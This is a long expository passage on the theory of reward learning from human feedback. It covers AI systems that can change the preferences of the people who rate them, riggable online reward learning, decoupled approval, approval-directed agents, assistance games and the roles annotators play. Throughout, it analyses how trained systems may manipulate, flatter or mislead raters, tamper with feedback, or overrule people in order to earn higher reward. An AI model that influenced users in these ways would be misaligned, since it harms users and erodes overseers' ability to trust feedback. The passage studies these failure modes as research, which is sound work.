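Lang and Forré describe a special case in which the two approaches are almost the same. Suppose that raters make mistakes only because they don't see everything, so that a capable network looking at the same material would do no better. The reward model can then learn to predict raters' answers in the ordinary way, as long as it reads only what the raters saw. When it later scores the policy, it reads the full record. The usual mistake is to let it read the full record during training too, which teaches it to attach the raters' approval to events they never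 saw. Limiting what it reads in training means nobody has to write down a belief model, but the developer relies on the network to carry its scores over correctly from partial records to full ones. Lang and Forré suggest testing this with simulated raters whose beliefs the experimenter knows.

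## Theory: systems that can change the people who rate them

The results so far assume that a rater's goal never changes, whatever the system does, though the rater may see badly or be biased towards long answers. But if someone uses an assistant every day for a year, their tastes, beliefs and moods will drift for unrelated reasons, and the assistant may also change them.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a user with health problems who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, the user tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise future satisfaction, it may do better by soothing the user's health worries than by reminding the user of them. The user ends up happy with the fast food, but would have been horrified by this at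 the start. To judge whether the assistant did well, we have to decide which of these two opinions counts.

### Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Processes

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that gives a number to each step. The best policy collects the largest expected total over a number of steps called the horizon, H. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, with five parts:

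- S, the states of the world.
- Θ, the rater states. A rater state θ covers anything in the person that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), a transition rule for the world and the rater together. It gives the probability that action a, taken in world state s with the rater in state θ, leads to s′ and θ′.
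- R_θ(s, a, s′), one reward function for each rater state.

Each reward function can also evaluate steps that happen while the person is in some other state. For example, a sober person has opinions about what a bartender should serve them when they are drunk.

Carroll and colleagues define R_θ informally as whatever the best available reward-learning method would produce if applied to the person in state θ. It therefore includes the person's biases and passing moods as well as their wants, much as the scores of a response-prediction model do. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could recover a person's "true" reward function, partly because of the impossibility results by Christiano and by Armstrong and Mindermann.

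Carroll and colleagues argue that making θ part of the world state and returning to a single reward function does not settle how to score a history of interactions. Doing so either means scoring each step as the person sees it at the time, which is only one of the possible choices, or leaves the choice open. They also prove that an ordinary MDP can represent any such choice if its states record the full history, but the difficulty is in making the choice.

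A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over all H steps, using the same θ throughout. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every rater state that the system could bring about.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has one world state, two rater states and two actions. At each step the system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob's two reward functions are:

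| Who evaluates | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

The value of 10 comes from a second example in the paper's appendix, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical. Natural Bob never wants to see the theories, even if he became a believer, while the believer always wants to see them. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

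Suppose a developer scores each step by Bob's opinion at that step. The first exposure costs 100, because natural Bob is judging it, and each later one earns 100. Over H steps the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1)

while doing nothing earns 10H.

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influence pays from the third step. It would still take three steps if doing nothing were worth 0, since the two policies would then tie at two. (An appendix table in the paper lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, which conflicts with these numbers and with the paper's main text.)

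Over the same ten steps, natural Bob would score the conversion at −1,000, and the Bob who exists at the end would score it at 1,000.

Carroll and colleagues answer the possible objection that natural Bob would have scored conversion far below −100 if it were really so bad. They point out that this amounts to letting him vote strategically against his later self. The believer could then raise his own scores in response, and the two would keep making their scores more extreme forever.

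The appendix example uses the same numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she gives a nudge −100, but when energised she gives it 100 and wants the nudges to come even when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob from conversion would want the trainer to nudge Diana, yet a rule that uses only the rewards and transitions must treat the two cases alike. Unlike in the length example, where the votes could not separate value from bias, the developer here has the complete and correct reward function for every rater state and still cannot determine the right behaviour from it. Carroll and colleagues concede that this is partly because the description leaves out morally relevant information, but they doubt that anyone could include all of it in practice.

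### What existing training methods maximise

Most training methods add up rewards without specifying which rater state the rewards came from. Carroll and colleagues work out what each method implicitly assumes.

Recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning usually treat a click or other engagement as the reward. Users click according to how they feel at that moment, so the system maximises real-time reward:

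R_θ0(step 0) + R_θ1(step 1) + … + R_θ(H−1)(step H−1)

This is the rule that converts Bob.

If the developer learns a reward model once and then trains a policy against it for many steps, the model scores every step by the preferences the person had at the beginning. Carroll and colleagues call this initial reward. The policy gains nothing by making the person's later opinions more favourable, so it would leave Bob alone if he started in his natural state. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns the reward model, the best policy keeps him one. If he returns to his natural state by chance, it converts him again, against his wishes at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their more everyday example is a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient approved of at the first session, when he still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. Retraining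 the reward model occasionally may not help, since a person whom the system has kept in one state may express the same preferences again.

Optimizing initial reward can also change people's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant trained on his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and remain one. Once he is a poet, he hates it, and his own evaluation is −10 at every step, but the assistant's training objective doesn't include that evaluation. The optimal policy would therefore stay the same no matter how unhappy he became.

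For language models, Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to final reward. An annotator judges a reply after reading all of it, so the rating reflects their opinion after the reply has influenced them. A reply can get a higher rating by flattering the annotator, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues see sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, as consistent with this. The comparison treats each token, the small piece of text a model produces at a time, as a step. If a step is a whole conversational turn, the same training optimises only one step ahead and better matches an objective they call myopic reward. In a long conversation, a chatbot would maximise real-time reward if trained on a thumbs-up after every turn, and final reward if trained on a single rating at the end.

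These matches are approximate. They assume that the system can infer a person's state from what it observes, that different people change in the same ways, and that training covers enough people and situations. They also fit best when users rate their own conversations. Paid annotators usually rate other people's conversations, which gives the system an incentive to influence the annotator instead of the user. If the assumptions fail, the learned reward mixes the ratings of many people in many states. Carroll and colleagues think such a mixture is unlikely to strike the right balance.

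### Eight objectives

Having found fault with the objectives in use, Carroll and colleagues compare eight in all, some from earlier work and some their own.

| Objective | Whose judgement scores a step | Main weakness | Best policy for Bob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The rater as they are at that step | Pays for moving the rater into a state that gives higher scores | Convert him |
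| Final reward | The rater as they are at the end | Ignores every earlier opinion, so it invites influence most strongly | Convert him, even with a horizon of 1 |
| Initial reward | The rater as they were at the start | Reward lock-in, and possible misery later | Keep him as he started |
| Natural shifts reward | The rater as they would have been at that step without the system | Cannot help people improve on their natural course, and can still push them off it | Leave him alone |
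| Constrained real-time reward | The rater at that step, but only policies that leave the rater's natural course unchanged are allowed | May permit little except doing nothing | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The rater now, ignoring all later steps | Some influence pays immediately, and the system is less capable | Leave natural Bob alone, keep a believer believing |
| Privileged reward | One rater state that somebody has chosen | Somebody has to choose it, and the policy can still move the rater away from it | Depends on the choice |
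| ParetoUD | Every rater state, each comparing the policy with doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies | Leave him alone |

Natural shifts reward leads to a bad outcome for Derek, though it may look like a sensible compromise. Without the assistant's influence he would go on wanting to be a poet, so the assistant encourages him towards a life he will hate. Constrained real-time reward prevents this by forbidding the encouragement.

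ParetoUD allows influence if every version of the person would accept it. A policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if its expected total reward is at least as high as inaction's when evaluated from every state the rater could reach. ParetoUD picks one of these policies that no other in the set beats for one state without doing worse for another. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would rank staying stuck last whether undecided, a cook or a teacher, so the assistant may encourage either career. Only inaction qualifies for Bob and Diana, which seems right for Bob but leaves Diana without her trainer's help.

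One case in the appendix is particularly damaging to real-time reward, because the person's two states agree with each other:

| Who evaluates | Do nothing | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uninfluenced rater | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced rater | 25 | 20 |

Both the original and the influenced rater would prefer the system to do nothing. Over ten steps, doing nothing throughout earns 50 points, but influencing at every step except the last earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The policy that influences the rater earns more because the influenced rater gives higher scores, even though neither version of the rater prefers what it does.

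This is awkward for reward models trained on comparisons. In both rows doing nothing scores 5 more than influence, so by the Bradley-Terry formula both raters would vote with the same probabilities. Votes taken within each state therefore contain no information about the extra 20 points. If the reward model can distinguish the two states, its training has to put some gap between them, but the votes don't determine what that gap is. Real-time reward would then depend on a number that no rater supplied. More generally, Carroll and colleagues point out that adding up rewards in this way assumes that scores can be compared between a person's different selves, which philosophers and economists dispute.

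### How far ahead the policy looks

Whether a system influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, which does nothing at every step, as the baseline. They define the natural reward evolution as the way the rater's state develops under this policy. A policy influences the rater if it changes the probabilities of that development. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the rater.

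This includes side effects. An objective that rewards only random behaviour counts as creating an influence incentive if that behaviour happens to change people. Some earlier definitions counted only cases where changing the person is a way to get more reward.

Researchers had given conflicting recommendations about whether to train systems over short or long horizons. Carroll and colleagues reconcile them by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

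**More kinds of influence become possible.** A policy trained on episodes of five steps cannot learn a way of changing people that takes ten.

**A longer horizon can make it worthwhile to influence the user.** Suppose a user gives ordinary replies 0.6 points per turn. An assistant could spend 20 turns steering the user towards easier requests, losing 0.3 points on each, after which its replies earn 0.7. It then needs another 60 turns, at an extra 0.1 points each, to recover the 6 points it lost. Steering therefore lowers the total score over a horizon of 50 turns but raises it over 100.

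The paper proves a general version for problems with a finite number of states and no randomness, where the rater has only two possible states and can't change back. Suppose the rater starts out uninfluenced. If some policy can achieve a higher long-run average of real-time reward per step after the change than any policy can achieve without ever causing it, then for every sufficiently long horizon all optimal policies influence the rater. This is because any reward lost in causing the change is finite, while the gain grows with every step. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the theorem doesn't cover Bob, who recovers as soon as the system stops.

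A longer planning horizon can be safer than a shorter one because it counts delayed harm. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, since the lost trust falls outside its horizon, while one that plans two or more steps ahead at every step chooses ordinary news. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The problem can still return at the end of an episode. In a two-step version of the example, the best policy for real-time reward shows news first and clickbait second, because there is no later step for the lost trust to affect.

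The effects can combine. In another of the paper's examples, influence is impossible with a horizon of 1, possible but suboptimal from 2 to 5, optimal from 6 to 15, and suboptimal again from 16 onwards. A real system also has several ways to influence people, so lengthening the horizon to eliminate clickbait could make it worthwhile to encourage addictive use, which takes longer to set up.

A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. A recommender that chooses each video separately may appear to look only one step ahead, but it will gradually favour sequences of videos that prolong sessions if it predicts how long the user's whole session will last after each choice and its developers keep retraining it on the sessions it produces. Carroll and colleagues show that this procedure reaches the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning when predictions are accurate and the environment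 is stable. They add that real recommenders are unlikely to meet those conditions fully.

### What goal inference adds

Suppose an assistant offers Bob conspiracy theories 23 times. He refuses the first three, but the material changes him and he accepts the other 20. A reward model that gives such material one fixed score fits his 87% acceptance rate by scoring it about 1.9 above refusing. A goal-inference model that assumes Boltzmann rationality and a fixed goal gets the same score. It treats the three refusals as noise and the 20 acceptances, which the assistant's influence produced, as evidence that Bob liked conspiracy theories all along.

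A better human model would let Bob's goal change and include the assistant's behaviour among the causes. It could then infer that he first disliked the material and later liked it, and estimate how much of the change the assistant caused. A developer would want to know this, but predicting Bob's next answer doesn't require working it out. Even with this model, the developer would still have to choose between Bob's earlier and later goals, which is the problem Carroll and colleagues start from.

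Goal inference helps more when a belief changed rather than a goal. Perhaps Bob always wanted true information, and the system persuaded him that the theories were true. A belief model like Lang and Forré's would then attribute both his early refusals and his later approval to that goal, and score the material by whether it is true. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change in what someone believes shouldn't normally count as a change in what they want, and mention scoring steps as the person would if their beliefs were correct. Somebody must then decide which beliefs are correct. Derek and Diana have also made no factual mistake, so correcting their beliefs wouldn't help in either case.

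### Learning processes that the learner can steer

Another problem arises when a system acts on what it has learned about a person's goal while it is still learning that goal. RLHF works this way when developers keep retraining the reward model as the policy changes, a case that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists.

Armstrong and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study this situation in general. An agent that maximises its reward function while still learning it can gain by manipulating the person giving feedback, so that it learns a goal that is easier to achieve. They distinguish learning processes that the agent can rig, those it can influence but not rig, and those it cannot influence at all.

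Suppose an assistant thinks a user is equally likely to want brief or detailed reports. A brief report is worth 10 to a user who wants one, a detailed report is worth 6 to a user who wants one, and the wrong kind is worth 0. If the assistant asks a neutral question and follows the answer, it expects a value of (10 + 6) / 2 = 8. It could also ask a leading question to which every user answers "brief". If it takes that answer at face value, it expects 10, so it prefers the leading question. This learning process is riggable because the assistant can push the result towards the goal that has the higher value.

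Suppose instead that the assistant can't ask leading questions but can show users a confusing leaflet, after which they are equally likely to ask for either kind. The leaflet doesn't shift the odds, so the process is not rigged. But if the leaflet is quicker than a proper conversation, an assistant that accepts whatever the user then says will use the leaflet instead, and its reports will match the user's original wish only by chance.

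An uninfluenceable process depends only on facts the agent cannot change, such as a note the user wrote yesterday. Learning the goal is then ordinary Bayesian updating, and the agent has nothing to gain by manipulating anyone.

Goal inference has an advantage here if its human model is right. An assistant whose human model predicts that everyone answers "brief" to the leading question learns nothing about the user's goal from the answer. The best it can then do is write a brief report, with an expected value of 5. Asking the neutral question has an expected value of 8, so it asks that instead. A response-prediction model lacks this protection because it represents only that the user will say "brief". Goal inference loses the protection too if its human model leaves out the effect of the question. The protection also depends on the user having a goal before the conversation starts, whereas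 Bob's goals change during his conversation.

Armstrong and colleagues give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable, and compare it in simple simulated tasks with processes that the agent can rig or influence. The agent learns the reward function it would have learned under some fixed reference behaviour, such as doing nothing. The method is closely related to natural shifts reward and has the same drawbacks. The agent has to predict what a person would have said in circumstances that never happened. Removing the motive to manipulate the learning also doesn't stop the policy from changing the person in other ways, as Derek's case shows.

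### Decoupled approval

Another remedy changes the question that the rater answers. Uesato and colleagues, in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), work with agents that learn from approval of individual actions and don't look ahead. Ordinarily the agent acts and the rater approves or disapproves of that action. If the action itself corrupts the rater's feedback, it earns the benefit of its own corruption. Decoupled approval separates the two:

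1. The policy draws an action and carries it out.
2. It independently draws a second action, the query, for the same situation.
3. The rater says how much they would approve of the query.
4. Training makes the query action more or less likely, according to the answer.

The corrupted answer now applies to whichever action the policy sampled as the query, so the action that caused the corruption gets no special credit.

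How well decoupled approval protects a human rater depends on what the corruption does. Suppose each round starts with natural Bob, the policy shows him conspiracy theories with probability p, and he answers after the action has affected him. Under ordinary approval, showing him the theories always earns 100 and doing nothing earns 10, so the policy learns to convert him. Under decoupled approval there are two cases.

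If conversion makes Bob give 100 to everything, the average approval for each query is:

- Show conspiracy theories: −100(1 − p) + 100p
- Do nothing: 10(1 − p) + 100p

The corrupted part, 100p, is the same in both, so it cancels. Doing nothing scores 110(1 − p) higher, so the policy learns to leave Bob alone.

If conversion changes Bob's taste as in the original example, he gives −100 to doing nothing. The second line becomes 10(1 − p) − 100p, and showing the theories scores higher whenever p is above about 0.35. A policy that starts by converting Bob half the time would learn to always convert him, while one that starts at 20% would learn to stop. Decoupling does better here than ordinary approval, which fails from any starting point, but it can't be relied on against influence that makes people like whatever influenced them. Asking Bob about the query before the other action reaches him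 would avoid the problem in the first round, but not in later rounds if he stayed converted.

In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the approval came from a reference agent's neural network, not from people. They treat that agent's behaviour as the ideal for the approval-based agents to match. They also compare a method that trains a detector on labelled examples of tampering and penalises the agent when the detector flags tampering. With human raters, someone would have to label which conversations manipulated the user and which merely persuaded them, and this requires much the same judgement as choosing among the eight objectives.

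### Influence compared with what?

Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward, ParetoUD and the counterfactual learning method all depend on a baseline. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. In their clickbait example they treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and say that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Silence is the natural candidate for a chatbot, but a user who gets no reply may well ask another chatbot, which will influence them too.

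*Constructive Alignment* (2026) allows a system to influence people's preferences within limits. Its rule, bounded influence, compares how a person's preferences develop under a candidate policy with how they would develop under a baseline policy, which need not be inaction. The rule limits both the total difference over the whole period and the difference at any single step. Where nobody can observe preferences directly, the paper suggests measuring how differently the person would act in a fixed situation. Setting both limits to zero gives something close to constrained real-time reward, while looser limits allow the kind of influence a tutor or a therapist has. However, the limits apply only to the size and speed of a change, and Bob's conversion and Diana's workout are the same size. Any limit tight enough to protect Bob would also stop the trainer, unless the developer sets different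 limits for the two cases.

The eight objectives have only been tested on small invented examples, with reward values that Carroll and colleagues chose. Such examples can show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. The formalism also gives people no direct way to say which changes in themselves they would welcome, because the reward functions evaluate the system's actions and not the change from one rater state to another. The paper also assumes that the developer knows every rater state and how each leads to the next, which a real developer would have to learn from feedback. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their negative conclusion, since choosing between selves remains difficult even for a developer who knows everything else.

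## Argument: what a rating should be taken to express

Carroll and colleagues give the developer no formula for choosing among the several versions of a rater. Some writers doubt that developers should train a system on any version of a rater's goal. Paul Christiano proposed using the rater's approval instead, while Stuart Russell and others who work on assistance games defend using the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would train systems on standards that suit each system's role. The choice of target determines which responses count as a rater's mistakes, and so whether a reward model should correct them.

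### Approval instead of goals

Christiano's approval-directed agent estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. It does not need an account of what the person ultimately wants. *Abstract approval-direction* compares this agent with one that maximises a utility function over outcomes.

Scoring an action is much easier for the person than scoring a whole future, because it takes only what the system itself knows. A whole future might last billions of years, and scoring it would take knowledge that nobody has. If a system must pick one of two boxes and one contains a diamond, the person only has to judge which box is more likely to contain it on the system's evidence. Deference also follows easily, because a system that believes it could help more by staying on will still switch off when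 told to, as long as the person would approve of it switching off.

The drawback is that the agent does only what looks good to the person. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

An approval-directed agent sounds like RLHF with a response-prediction model, but it uses the person's current judgement, before the action has affected them. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 reassessment, explains that, as with initial reward, the agent gains nothing by brainwashing the person, because the person scores that plan beforehand and dislikes it.

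The reassessment raises two difficulties. No person could inspect the billions of plans such an agent might consider, so a learned substitute has to do it, and its judgments may diverge from the person's. The substitute also knows no more than the person does, so it can't judge a plan that relies on science the person doesn't understand. The author doubts that iterated distillation and amplification (the IDA of the title), Christiano's scheme for building such agents, solves either problem.

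The proposal also takes a person's approval to mean their approval on reflection, which brings back much of what it was meant to avoid. In the earlier example, raters chose the longer answer 73% of the time. With more time and a visible word count, they might choose it 60% of the time, and with an expert to advise them, 45%. To say which figure expresses approval on reflection, the developer has to decide how much time, information and advice the raters should have. Each choice divides the original votes into value and error, just as an error model does. Christiano himself calls defining reflection a tricky philosophical problem.

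He would rather carry out the reflection than define it. A person might spend a week working through a decision with the help of existing AI systems, and the developer would train on the result. This seems better than relying on an assumption about the rater's mind, because other people can inspect the procedure. But he leaves open whether it would inform the person well enough. He also worries that a system could optimise its proposed actions so heavily for approval that just looking at them would distort a person's judgement.

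Reflection doesn't settle what the ratings mean either. In one of Christiano's examples, a system thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the system drives across. To prevent this, the ratings must also express how much worse a collapse is than a detour.

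Approval-direction therefore still needs a model of the human, though a less demanding one. Christiano argues that even if we want to infer values from behaviour, it would be easier to infer how a person wants an AI system to behave than how they want the world to be.

### Goals as the target, answers as evidence

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences. The machine should start out uncertain about what they are and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. He formalises this as an assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. On this view, a rating is one piece of behaviour among many, and the machine has to interpret it.

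Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to defer to people. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to someone and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Letting the person veto the action is worth 6 if the person always judges correctly, because they block it whenever it would be bad. If the person judges wrongly a fraction e of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is less than 2 when e is above 0.4. A machine that treats answers as evidence will therefore overrule people whom its human model rates as unreliable enough. If the model underestimates their reliability, the machine will overrule people who were right.

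*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses assistance games to criticise RLHF. It argues that RLHF systems can fool annotators, and that a system trained to produce single, highly rated replies has little incentive to ask what the user meant. In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on the person's real goal rather than their feedback, so the assistant gets no reward for fooling them.

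This works in training only if something other than the rater supplies the real goal. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, people built houses in the game Minecraft from a plan that the assistant couldn't see, and the software scored both the people and the assistant by that plan. For chatbots, they suggest that one language model could play a user with a written task while another judges whether the conversation accomplished it. Nobody has a written record of what a real rater wants, so a developer who learns from real ratings still has only the answers and a human model.

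The same experiments show that a standard model of human behaviour can fit real players badly. One simulated player was trained only to pursue the goal, in a way that approximates Boltzmann rationality. After five minutes it had built 96% of the house, compared with 42% for the human players, and it predicted their actions poorly. The simulated players that produced the best assistants both imitated recorded players and planned towards the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what a machine learns from a person's action depends on what it assumes about their whole policy, including what they would have done with a different goal.

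Russell lists changing preferences as an open problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preferences change between rounds and scores each round by the preferences they hold at the time. This is the real-time rule that converts Bob, so it is safe only if the assistant can't influence the person's preferences.

An assistant might also help without inferring any goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the influence a person's actions have on what happens, so that the person can finish tasks in fewer steps. The method suits Overcooked, the cooperative game it was tested on, better than a question about medication, where the user needs a correct answer.

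### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target, however accurately a system infers them, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. In their account, a rater who compares a blunt, accurate reply with a gentle, vague one first evaluates honesty and kindness separately, then weighs them for the situation, and then chooses. An ordinary reward model learns only from the choice, so it may guess badly how the same rater would choose if the user were a grieving relative instead of a surgeon.

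They say that reward learning treats preferences as having four properties that they often lack:

- **Static.** People change their preferences by learning and reflecting, and sometimes on purpose, as when someone practises an art form in order to appreciate it.
- **Complete.** Some options can't be ranked. Someone may be unable to say whether it is better to stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or to emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom.
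- **Acontextual.** People weigh their values differently in different situations, so a judgement about one task may not carry over to another.
- **Asocial.** Many preferences depend on other people and on shared norms, such as a parent's concern for a child.

Incomplete preferences are easy to confuse with indifference. If a rater is equally likely to choose either of two options, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the options equal scores. If one option then improves slightly, an indifferent rater should start to prefer it, but a rater who can't compare the options may remain just as undecided. A single score for each option can represent only the indifferent rater.

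Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more to how developers describe RLHF than to how they use it. Annotators usually answer questions such as how well a robot achieved its goal or how well a reply followed instructions. They are judging how good something is as an example of its kind, so an annotator can judge that a summary of a football match is good without wanting to read about football. On this view, ratings are data from which a system can learn an approximate standard, and developers don't have to look for a "true reward function" in anyone's head.

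The standard for a general-purpose chatbot would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what a user wants, doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, and may refuse to harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate the standard.

A goal-inference model should therefore infer the standard that a paid annotator is applying, which other people can also apply and argue about. The annotator's own goal may be to finish work on time, and inferring that would be useless. The votes for longer answers still don't show whether annotators value length or are biased towards it. To distinguish the two, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, so that judgements made after longer thought count for more.

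### Replies and richer models of value

A defender of reward learning can reply that most ratings concern narrow tasks, where a single score works well enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely agree. When buying groceries or checking homework, people usually know how to weigh quality against cost or correctness against length. Their objection applies mainly to assistants that help someone in many situations over a long time.

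A supporter of assistance games can add that the hidden goal need not be a private wish. For Laidlaw and colleagues, it can be any information that defines the task, such as a set of tests for a program, so it could be a standard. Russell also points to versions of the game in which people don't know their own preferences. This seems to me a good defence of inference, but it doesn't justify the single score, which still ranks options that the person can't compare.

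A chatbot must also send some reply, so its training has to weigh honesty against kindness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this within a given context. One option they mention is to learn a separate reward model for each value and weight the models according to context.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) takes the criticism further, arguing that a record of preferences mixes a person's values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct for this by asking what people would prefer with full information, but the preferences themselves don't determine what counts as full information. The same objection applies to asking what people would approve of on reflection. The paper also criticises written principles, such as the constitutions that some developers give their models, arguing that plain text has no structure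 that separates values from slogans or supports reliable reasoning about new cases.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which represent what a person cares about together with the reasons for it. An assistant with such a model might recognise that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. They describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, so a developer could not yet simply adopt it.

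### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, gives three possible reasons for a developer to act on an annotator's judgement. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may have authority to decide, as a representative panel of the public might.

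Suppose a user asks how long a healthy adult can go without food, and a chatbot replies frankly, with figures. One hundred annotators judge the reply, and 73 say it is harmful.

| Role of the annotators | What the 73 votes are | When a vote is mistaken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | Attempts to say what the designers would say | When the designers would disagree |
| Evidence about facts | Fallible reports on whether the reply would hurt people | When the reply would not hurt people |
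| Evidence about a community | A sign that about 73% of the community considers the reply harmful | When it misreports the community's view |
| Authority | A decision | Only when it rests on no reasonable view of harm |

Coyne applies these roles to how developers select, instruct and check annotators and combine their answers. The argument also seems to imply, though Coyne does not say so, that correcting raters' errors in reward modelling makes sense when raters extend the designers' judgement or supply evidence, but overrules them when they have authority.

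The votes in the example have log-odds of 1. Suppose the developer believes that annotators overreact to frank replies about fasting, and that this adds 1.5 to the log-odds. Subtracting it leaves −0.5, which corresponds to 38% of votes calling the reply harmful, so the reward model now treats the reply as acceptable.

If the annotators' role is to extend the designers' judgement, this correction is legitimate and fairly easy to check. The designers can judge a sample of replies themselves and compare their ratings with the annotators', so they can measure the 1.5 instead of assuming it. This largely removes the identifiability problem, because the designers can observe the target directly.

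If the votes are evidence about physical harm, the correction is also legitimate, but the developer needs outside knowledge, perhaps from doctors, to justify the 1.5. Lang and Forré's belief models apply to this case. If the votes are evidence about a community's standards, the developer should correct for an unrepresentative sample, but not for a reaction that the community shares.

If the annotators have authority, subtracting 1.5 reverses a decision that was theirs to make. The developer could still discard accidental clicks, or show the panel the doctors' evidence and ask it to vote again. A response-prediction model suits this case better because it does not adjust the votes. But it will score many replies that the panel never saw, and its predictions for those replies are not the panel's decisions.

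Few existing systems raise this problem. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no authority, and that a group has it only if it is random or representative and the developer in effect agrees to be bound by it. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning their 2022 InstructGPT model to their own preferences, and they selected annotators partly by agreement with their own labels. Coyne classes this as extension. In their 2022 work, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit, which Coyne reads as treating the annotators as evidence.

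Developers can't combine the roles freely. Coyne considers authority and extension incompatible, because choosing annotators who agree with the designers removes the independence that authority requires. Evidence and authority can go together, as they do in a jury. Vague instructions also lead some annotators to guess at company policy while others give their own opinion. If developers then fit a reward model using a single human model for all annotators, they will misinterpret some of the votes.

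Coyne recommends collecting and modelling different kinds of judgement separately. Annotators would provide evidence on whether a medication dose is correct, extend the designers' preferences on tone, and have authority over whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. If the inference above is right, goal inference suits the judgement about the dose, and response prediction suits the one about the controversy. Someone must still decide how to weigh the judgements when they conflict, and Coyne points out that the weighting could also come from the designers, the evidence or a representative panel.

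## Experiments with people who teach and rate machines

Coyne's three roles concern what an annotator's answer should count as, not how the annotator arrives at it. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets a goal that everyone knows and can compare people's answers with it. Several such experiments test an assumption of the simplest reward models, that a rater's answer is a fixed function of the output shown.

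### The same step from three different dogs

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ran from a mild electric shock and scolding, through "Do Nothing" at zero, to praise and treats.

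Each participant watched three runs, and the feedback had no effect on the runs. In the first two, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third run every dog took the detour, so all participants judged the same first step and only the dog's earlier behaviour differed.

| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean feedback on the step | Median | Standard deviation |
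| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Feedback after bad behaviour differed from feedback in each of the other two groups (p < 0.01), while the alright and good groups did not differ detectably from each other. The praise in the first row is less certain, because it was significant only in a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the gap between mean and median means that some people punished the improved dog quite hard.

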